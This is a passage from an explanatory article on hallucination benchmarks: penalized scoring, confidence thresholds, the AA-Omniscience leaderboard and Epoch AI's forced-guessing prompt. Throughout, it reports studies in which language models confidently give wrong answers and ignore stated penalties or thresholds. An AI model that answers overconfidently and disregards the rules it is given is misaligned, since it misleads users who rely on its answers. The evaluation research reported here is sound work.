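| GPT-5 | 44 | 14 | 30 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 15 | 32 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |

The check avoids roughly two to four errors for each correct answer it loses. It therefore raises the scores of all four models at a penalty of 1 point, and GPT-5's score at a penalty of about a quarter of a point.

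The gain under an open rubric with no penalty (L = 0) has a different cause. The instructions there forbid abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding inconsistent ones. This raised accuracy by one or two points. Doing the same under a closed rubric would probably also raise accuracy, so the difference between the two rubrics at L = 0 comes partly from the change in method, not only from stating the rule.

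The comparison at L = 1 is easier to interpret because the check works the same way under both rubrics. Stating the penalty raises the score on its own, and so does running the check. GPT-5 scores 0.05 with neither, 0.18 with the penalty stated, 0.28 with the check and 0.30 with both. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each gain about as much from the stated penalty as from the check. Stating the penalty takes much less computation, since the check requires two answers and a comparison for every question.

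Even with the penalty stated, the models fell well short of what they could have scored. A model that declined to answer exactly the questions it would get wrong would have a net score equal to its accuracy. Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.46 out of a possible 0.71 or so, and GPT-5 scored 0.18 out of about 0.50.

At penalties of 3 and 9, the check again improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth of each model's answers were wrong, although the instructions set the threshold at 90%. Kalai and colleagues interpret these scores as strong overconfidence.

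### Why Claude Opus 4.5 changes places

Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last of the four on closed-rubric accuracy. It moves up to second, behind Gemini 3 Pro, at a penalty of L = 1, but drops back to last when the question includes that penalty.

Its accuracy is low partly because it declined to answer about a third of the questions under the closed rubric, while the other models declined 7% or fewer. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.01. It still had the lowest accuracy, but the gap between it and Grok 4 shrank from 12 percentage points to 3.

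At L = 1 with a closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5's caution is an advantage because the other models are guessing. They guess less when the penalty is included in the question. Grok 4's score then rises by 0.20 and GPT-5's by 0.13, but Claude Opus 4.5's rises by only 0.07. It was already cautious, so it had less to gain from the instruction, and it could also answer somewhat fewer of the questions correctly.

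These ranks are weak evidence of which model is best. Kalai and colleagues warn that the experiment is not a controlled comparison, because they used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost. A model may score higher only because it reasons at greater length by default. Claude Opus 4.5 also took second place by a narrow margin, scoring 0.07 against 0.05 for GPT-5 and 0.02 for Grok 4.

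### Users rarely state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot a question do not usually state a penalty for a wrong answer. They add that a closed-rubric benchmark with a suitable penalty for each question could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, although setting those penalties would be difficult. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but do not quantify the differences.

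The researchers argue that open rubrics remove the reward for guessing in every setting, because a model can guess when a benchmark explicitly asks it to and remain cautious elsewhere. People similarly guess more in exams than in daily life because they know when they are taking an exam. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined 63% of the questions when it had no instructions, but still beat o4-mini on accuracy when it had to guess.

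When told to guess, the two models had nearly identical error rates, 76.7% and 79.3%. With no instructions, o4-mini made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. A benchmark whose open rubric only asked for best guesses would miss this difference, which is the one that matters most to an ordinary user. Stated penalties above zero would show whether a model can abstain when asked to, but only a closed-rubric run shows whether it abstains without being asked. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether choosing models by their open-rubric scores leads to models that are more careful in ordinary use.

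### Independent tests of stated penalties

An open rubric is informative only if models can adjust to the rule. Other researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026, and several found that models adjusted little or not at all.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100 points), allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximize their expected score. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question. Models trained for long reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the others.

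Models may fail to abstain because they don't detect their own uncertainty, or because they detect it and answer anyway. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by asking ten models for an answer and a confidence figure, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. Neither the confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much as the penalty rose.

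The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the break-even point. They used penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and divided the scores by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable. Always abstaining then scores 0, and always being wrong scores close to −1. GPT-5-mini's score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, and the other nine models would also have improved. The confidence figures therefore contained useful information that the models had not used. However, the figures were much too high, and none of the ten models would have reached 0.

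GPT-5-mini's result is surprising, given how often it declined SimpleQA questions even with no penalty. This may be partly because SimpleQA questions are about isolated facts, and a missing name may be easier for a model to detect than a flaw in a long argument. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a request for the model's "best answer" alongside the option to abstain. Wang and colleagues tried telling models in a second prompt to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

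Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did find that a stated threshold affected when a model abstained. They measured the model's confidence in its chosen answer, then gave it a threshold and the option to abstain. Both the threshold and the confidence helped to predict when it would abstain, but confidence had more weight, with a one-point rise in confidence offsetting about one and a half points of threshold.

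The model was also too cautious. When it is 80% confident in an answer, it should answer at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 67%. If the same relation holds at lower confidence, a model that is 50% confident would be as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 22%. This model's decisions therefore changed with the stated number but did not follow the rule.

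### The wording and the number

A model that abstains more often may be responding to the mention of abstaining rather than following the threshold. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using the exact prompt wording from the *Nature* experiments. The prompt instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold, and states the credit for abstaining. The main test used 12 versions of four openly available models with three to eight billion parameters. Several larger open models served as a comparison.

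Moon separately varied the threshold and whether to include an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of questions on which each abstained.

| Model | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Extra line, no rule | Extra line, 50% | Extra line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
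| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Average of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced abstention, when it should have increased it. With the line, the smallest models already abstained so often that their abstention rates had little room to rise. That can't explain the results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, whose rates had plenty of room to rise but changed by only three points.

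Moon also looked at individual questions. A model whose confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold should never decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the 12 versions made such inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may not be mistakes, because the stated threshold might change a model's confidence.

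The models may not have been able to estimate their chances of being right, so Moon gave them a prompt with their own answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, so it could partly apply the rule when given the probability, but this ability hardly affected its decisions when it had to judge its own answers.

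Small changes in phrasing also affected abstention rates. At a threshold of 75%, the original wording led to abstention on 20% of questions, while two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. A plain request to say "I don't know" when the model does not know the answer, with no threshold, led to 55%. Moon cites similar findings by other researchers, including Kim and Jung, who found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Open-rubric scores are therefore risky to compare across benchmarks that phrase the same rule differently.

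Moon's results do not overturn those of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models were much larger and did abstain more as the threshold rose. Both studies found models scoring below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%. The larger models in Moon's study tended to respond more when they had the probability, which suggests that the ability improves with scale. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the leading models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested ignored penalties of up to 100. Their prompts stated the points at stake, while the *Nature* wording gives the confidence threshold directly, so the model doesn't have to calculate it.

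A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which Moon also summarizes, found that models declined more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, though not as many as they should have. The models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This suggests that those models, at least, had difficulty combining the steps.

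### Enforcing a threshold or training for one

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it whether the answer was true, and used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability. A separate program then released only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. This time, fewer answers came through as the threshold rose: 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line.

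The conversion did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program released too many answers at the 75% threshold and did worse than if it had abstained on everything.

Training is more effective than prompting if the penalty is fixed. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for wrong answers in its reward. The copy trained without a penalty got 11.4% of the test problems wrong and almost never declined to answer. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong and declined 34%. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the copy trained without a penalty scores about −0.25 per problem and the copy trained with a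 penalty of 10 scores about 0.35.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained another copy on a mixture of stated penalties from 0 to 10, to teach a single model to follow whatever penalty was stated in the prompt. It abstained only slightly more at higher penalties, and it did not match the copies trained for one penalty each.

Moon trained OLMo 3 on thresholds of 50% and 90% and then tested it on others. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding a request to keep the reply to a few words made it answer 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold.

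## AA-Omniscience: a public ranking that subtracts points for errors

In November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues released their preprint, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis began ranking language models by a score that subtracts a point for every wrong answer. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company shares their objection to scoring without a penalty. It accepts such scoring for work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful, but argues that a model should never make up facts.

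### Questions written by GPT-5

The benchmark began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) say in their paper, *AA-Omniscience*, that they chose fields in which people increasingly use language models and need precise facts. Together these fields account for 44% of American wages.

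Artificial Analysis used an automated agent running on GPT-5 to write the questions for AA-Omniscience, whereas OpenAI had hired people to write SimpleQA. The agent wrote questions from authoritative, recent documents, then revised or removed the poor ones. Artificial Analysis also tested every question on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

The agent mainly revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 was last modified, since the answer is a fact about a web page rather than the programming language.

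Automation makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing may suit other models in the GPT-5 family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The company published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private, so that developers could not train their models on the whole set.

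### Four labels and three scores

The questions are closed-book. The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer, and to say if it does not know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This falls between a closed and an open rubric. The prompt states that an error is worse than an abstention but not by how much, so the model cannot work out how confident it needs to be before answering.

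A grader then assigns one of four labels. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the reference answer or is equivalent to it | "24.8" |
| Partially correct | Accurate and nearly complete, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" |
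| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference or differs in meaning | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
| Not attempted | Gives no answer, or states a lack of knowledge | A reply that the model is not certain without checking a source |

The grader can also mark an answer partially correct because it is too detailed, such as a profit of $28.1 million when the reference is $28 million. Software versions have to match exactly, so "1.5" is an error when the reference is "1.5.0". If a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, the grader counts the answer as an abstention, even though one of the names is right.

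With c correct answers, p partially correct answers, i errors and a abstentions, the number of questions is n = c + p + i + a. Artificial Analysis reports three scores:

- accuracy = c/n;
- AA-Omniscience Index = 100(c − i)/n;
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The index is the net score multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues took the penalized score that Wei and colleagues had proposed and set the penalty at 1, which makes the break-even confidence 50%. Partially correct answers and abstentions both score zero.

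*CRAG* (2024), an earlier benchmark from Meta, uses nearly the same rule to score systems that retrieve documents before they answer. A perfect answer earns 1 point, a useful answer with minor errors 0.5, a missing answer 0 and an incorrect answer −1. The main difference is that a nearly right answer earns half a point on CRAG but nothing on AA-Omniscience.

The hallucination rate is a share of the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly. To get errors as a share of all questions, multiply the rate H by 1 − A, where A is accuracy. The index is therefore

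100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

This formula lets readers check any two of the published scores against the third.

### The launch results

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36. The errors for all four, and the index for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are calculated from the rounded scores in the paper and announcement. The last column shows what the index would be if each error subtracted half a point.

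| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Errors, share of all questions (%) | Index | Index with L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 48 | 31 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | just above 0 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 | 14 |

GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or 49% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, with three fewer correct answers per hundred questions than GPT-5 but about 18 fewer wrong ones.

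Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, also finished ahead of GPT-5, despite giving less than half as many correct answers. (The announcement lists Haiku's hallucination rate as both 26% and 28%, but Haiku beats GPT-5 with either figure.) This result depends heavily on the penalty for errors. GPT-5 gave 23 more correct answers per hundred questions and about 28 more errors, so the two models tie at a penalty of about 0.83. At a penalty of 0.5, GPT-5 is well ahead. Claude Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 depends less on the penalty, since it holds at any value above about 0.16.

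The overall ranking also hides differences between subjects. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A smaller version of Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, came 16th overall but seventh in science. Among models with published weights, larger ones generally knew more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, scored higher than larger and newer Kimi K2 models because it guessed less often.

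### More reasoning can mean more errors

Artificial Analysis adds new models to a live leaderboard and lists many of them several times, at different levels of reasoning effort. The *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of March 4, 2026 gives accuracy and hallucination rates for 254 model settings. The next table uses those figures to compare settings of the same model.

| Model | Setting | Accuracy (%) | Errors, share of all questions (%) | Index |
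|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No reasoning | 45.2 | 41.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maximum effort | 46.4 | 32.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal effort | 18.2 | 72.3 | −54.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium effort | 22.2 | 33.0 | −10.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | High effort | 24.0 | 41.1 | −17.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | No reasoning | 20.8 | 52.4 | −31.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | Reasoning | 27.3 | 69.1 | −41.7 |

After the first SimpleQA results, OpenAI suggested that models may use extra reasoning to notice when they lack an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 fits that explanation, since reasoning barely raised its accuracy but removed about a fifth of its errors. GPT-5 mini fits it only up to medium effort. Going from medium to high effort added two correct answers per hundred questions and eight wrong ones. Z AI's GLM-4.6 made far more errors with reasoning than without. All three models were most accurate at their highest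 reasoning setting, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would pick the worse setting for GLM-4.6 and miss the best one for GPT-5 mini.

### The leaders from March to December 2026

The March leaderboard contains a clear example of progress that accuracy misses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered slightly fewer questions correctly than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but its share of errors fell from 40% to 22%. Its index was 33, against 16 for the older model. The table follows several leading models through the year, with errors and correct given attempted calculated from the published scores. (Correct given attempted here leaves out partial answers.)

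| Model | Date | Accuracy (%) | Index | Errors, share of all questions (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Correct given attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March | 56 | 16 | 40 | 91 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 55 | 33 | 22 | 50 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 57 | 20 | 37 | 86 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August | 65 | 43 | 22 | 63 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 67 | 43 | 24 | 73 | 74 |
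| Claude Fable 5.2 | December, new questions | 79 | 67 | 12 | 57 | 87 |

On April 24, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, with 57%, but third on the index, with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was unchanged since March, GPT-5.5 gave about two more correct answers and 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that case, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher at any penalty above roughly 0.1 points per wrong answer.

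Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both rankings by August 18, when Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 65% and an index of 43. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, was two points more accurate but had the same index, because its errors rose about as much as its correct answers. On September 5, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher at its "high" effort setting than at the more demanding "xhigh".

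A one-point lead is small. Each published score comes from a single run. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005, which is half a point if they measured it before multiplying scores by 100. The standard deviation reflects only chance variation between runs, and a different set of 6,000 questions would shift the scores further.

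Scores can also change when Artificial Analysis replaces the grader. The first grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more often than the alternatives the company tried, including GPT-5. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company switched to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026 and to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. A change of grader may explain why GPT-5.1 ranked below Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 4.8, at launch but had an index above 5 in March.

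### Version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark and renamed the index the net score. It removed the questions that models mostly answered correctly, along with the 600 it had published, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also added some new questions, and the revised set has 3,000 in total. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

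Removing easy questions lowers the net score even if a model's knowledge and caution stay the same. Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and 22 incorrectly, for a net score of 43. Removing 20 of the questions it got right leaves 45 correct answers and 22 errors out of 80, for a net score of 29. The hallucination rate stays at 63%, because it is the share of errors among the 35 questions the model didn't answer correctly. Whether a model's net score is above or below zero therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are.

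Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard confirms that most models scored lower after the change. Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain why Claude Fable 5.2 reached 67 by early December, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the old questions. The company also published a new sample of questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so developers can use the public sample to estimate their overall score. Comparing scores on the two sets again later could show whether models have been trained on the public questions.

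### Are the two rankings converging?

In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 at its three highest effort settings held the top three places on both accuracy and net score, in the same order. At launch, different models had led the two rankings. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed on six dates.

| Date | First on accuracy | First on index or net score | Settings in both top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
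| November 2025 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 |
| March 4, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| April 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| August 18, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| September 16, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 1 |
| Early December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 |

The overlap goes up and down with no steady trend. On September 16, Artificial Analysis had different models in first place on the two lists, less than a month after the two top threes had matched exactly. Three places are also too few to judge by, especially when one model can fill all of them.

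The March data allow a broader comparison, though only for one date. Seven of the ten settings with the highest accuracy were also in the top ten on the index. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 20 and 35 of their top 50, whereas unrelated rankings would share only about ten of their top 50. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to the index, but some models ranked very differently on the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort was 15th on accuracy and fifth on the index, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17th on accuracy and 41st on the index. Checking whether the rankings are converging would require repeating this comparison with the full December results.

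Rankings by accuracy and by net score should agree more as models improve, because higher accuracy narrows the range of possible net scores. A model with accuracy A has a net score of 100A if it never gives a wrong answer, and 100(2A − 1) if it answers every question. For GPT-5.5, with 57% accuracy, the range was 14 to 57, so a model with much lower accuracy could outscore it by abstaining more often instead of answering wrongly. For Claude Fable 5.2, with 79%, the range is 58 to 79, so no model with accuracy below 58% can beat it on net score, even with no wrong answers. Replacing easy questions with harder ones has the opposite effect, because it lowers accuracy and so lets errors affect the ranking more.

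### The model that never answers

A program that declined every question would have an index of 0. At launch, that would have placed it fourth of 36, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jackson and colleagues point this out but reply that no model came close to declining everything, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

The problem persisted as the leaderboard grew. In March 2026, only 16 of the 254 settings had an index above zero, so the silent program would have come 17th. By August, a real model, MiniCPM5-1B, behaved much like it, with a hallucination rate of 1%. The model has about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. Its errors cannot have exceeded about 1.5% of the questions, so its index was at least −1.5, however few answers it knew. Only 17 settings in the March list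 scored above −1.5.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, and the break-even confidence would fall from 50% to 33%. The silent program would still score 0. On the March figures, 53 of the 254 settings would score higher than it, up from 16, but it would still rank above about four-fifths of the list. Artificial Analysis kept the penalty at 1 in version 1.1.

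The high rank of a program that never answers may not be a fault in the formula. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than one that never answers those questions. The program ranks high because the questions were chosen for being hard for models. It would be useless to someone asking a mixture of easy and hard questions, and it would rank near the bottom on a benchmark that included more easy ones.

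### What the hallucination rate hides

The hallucination rate is even easier to lower by staying silent, since a model that never answers has a perfect rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B held first place on this measure in August and September. In December, LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, was third with 8%. (The March leaderboard listed 0% for Claude Opus 4.1, but its rate at launch was 48%, so that figure is probably missing data.)

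A more serious weakness is that a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more, because the denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a model answers 30 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. Its hallucination rate is 20/70, or 29%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, doubling its correct answers to 60 while still getting 20 wrong, the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%.

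Real models show the same effect. In March, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 17%, their hallucination rates were 50% and 26%. Someone who read these rates as the chance of receiving a wrong answer would wrongly conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro was about twice as risky.

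The questions in the denominator also differ between models. For a weak model they include many moderately hard ones, while for a strong model they are mostly the hardest in the set. A model may find it easier or harder to recognize that it doesn't know an obscure court case than to notice a mistake about a familiar one. The rate therefore mixes a model's ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge with the difficulty of the questions it missed. Partial answers add a smaller distortion because they lower the rate even when the model expresses no doubt.

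These faults matter beyond this leaderboard because Artificial Analysis also uses the hallucination rate in its composite ranking of models. The rate does measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. For that narrower purpose, it is best read alongside accuracy.

The December results show why both the net score and the hallucination rate are useful. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher net score than either, despite a hallucination rate of about 57% and errors on about 12% of all questions. If each error subtracted three points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. Gemini 4 Argon would then need an accuracy of only about 50% to overtake it.

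## Epoch AI's decision to suppress abstention

Epoch AI uses SimpleQA Verified, Google's 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA, to measure how much models know. Since August 27, 2026, it has ended every question with an instruction to guess. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, tells models that a wrong answer is worse than no answer and subtracts a point for each error.

### The instruction and its tests

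Before the change, Epoch AI sent models only the question, and they could decline to answer. Epoch AI reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI publishes only the share of questions answered correctly, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have scored above 18%, even if every answer it gave was correct.

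Generality Labs recommended an instruction against abstaining and worked with Epoch AI to develop and test it. They tested nine wordings, plus the question with no instruction, on 12 models and all 1,000 questions, which comes to 120,000 responses at one response per question. The effort was probably worthwhile, because Moon found that small changes in phrasing substantially affect abstention.

The chosen wording describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. It adds that "an uncertain guess is far more useful to me than 'I don't know'" and asks for a single best guess. The average abstention rate across the models Epoch AI re-evaluated fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

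Epoch AI considers an admission of ignorance more desirable than a wrong answer, and says so in its description of the grader, which still has a separate label for abstentions. It tells the model otherwise in the instruction because it wants to know what the model would say if it had to answer.

### Why unequal guessing distorts a comparison of knowledge

Let p be the probability that a model's best guess at a question is right. If the model answers every question, its expected accuracy is the average of p over the whole benchmark, which depends only on what the model knows. If it answers only when p is above some cut-off, the questions below the cut-off contribute nothing, and its expected accuracy is

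(sum of p over the questions it answers) / n.

A model's accuracy depends on both what it knows and how confident it must be to answer rather than abstain. When the prompt contains only the question, each model applies its own confidence threshold, so a difference in accuracy between two models may come from their knowledge or their thresholds.

In the following invented example, Model C would be at least as likely as Model D to get each question right if both had to answer. With no instruction, Model C answers only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and Model D always guesses.

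| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right on 30 familiar questions | 90% | 80% |
| Chance on 30 half-familiar questions | 30% | 20% |
| Chance on 40 obscure questions | 5% | 5% |
| Bare question: correct | 27 | 32 |
| Bare question: errors | 3 | 68 |
| Told to guess: correct | 38 | 32 |
| Told to guess: errors | 62 | 68 |

On the bare question, the model that knows less comes first. Telling both to guess puts them in the right order.

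The cut-off also depends on the prompt, which is a reason to control it. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to admit ignorance. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 23% of that benchmark's questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning did so on about 61%. The gap between the two models was 38 points on AA-Omniscience and 80 points when Epoch AI gave them only the question. The two benchmarks ask different questions, so the prompt may not fully explain why the gaps differ.

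Knowledge is worth measuring separately even for models that can search the web. Artificial Analysis, which made the opposite choice about scoring, gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to software tools. A model that hasn't learned what the letters stand for may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

The change also suits how Epoch AI uses its results. Epoch AI says its top priority in benchmarking is tracking the state of the art. SimpleQA Verified is one of 59 benchmarks in its composite index, and according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort to capture the upper end of its capabilities. A score that is low because the model declined to answer is a poor measure of that upper end.

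Forced guessing is easier to defend on SimpleQA Verified because lucky guesses rarely succeed. The questions have no answer options, and about 22% of the answers are dates, 20% people, 19% numbers and 15% places. A blind guess at any of these is almost always wrong, so a model that guesses correctly usually has some relevant knowledge, even if too little to make the answer reliable. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing would get about a quarter of the questions right, and Epoch AI rescales such benchmarks so that random guessing scores zero.

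There is also little evidence that telling a model to guess makes its other answers worse. When Kalai and colleagues told o4-mini never to abstain, its accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed. However, their wording differed from Epoch AI's, and a model could conceivably put less effort into a task described as a game.

Making all models guess does not remove every source of unfairness. Epoch AI suspects that the questions were in the training data of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Scores also depend on technical settings. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a public implementation of the two benchmarks, warns that GPT-5 nano's accuracy falls if its output is limited to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

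### How far the order can move

Epoch AI's note on the change gives abstention rates but no scores for the same model with and without the instruction. Other results allow a rough estimate of a model's gain, which is the share of questions it used to decline multiplied by the fraction of those it gets right when it has to guess.

Experiments by Kalai and colleagues on the original SimpleQA suggest two values for that fraction. GPT-5-mini got about 9.4% of its additional answers right. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of the questions and gained nine points when told to guess, which implies a success rate of roughly 27%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained most in Epoch AI's figures. If their success rates fall within this range, Haiku would gain roughly 8 to 22 points and Sonnet roughly 6 to 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro could gain no more than two points. The average gain across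 the re-evaluated models would be only one to four points, because most of them seldom declined.

Gains of this size would not be enough to overtake the leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have scored at most 36% on the bare question, so another 17 points would bring it to at most 53%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

The ranking is much less secure lower down. The next table uses the launch results that Haas and colleagues published for SimpleQA Verified, when the models had not been told to guess. For each pair of models, it shows what fraction of its unanswered questions the model that abstained more would have to guess correctly to match the other model's accuracy. The calculation ignores the other model's own gain from guessing, which would be under a point for these models at the success rates above.

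| Cautious model | Abstentions (%) | Rival | Rival's lead in accuracy (points) | Guesses that must be right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.5 | o4-mini | 3.8 | 6 |
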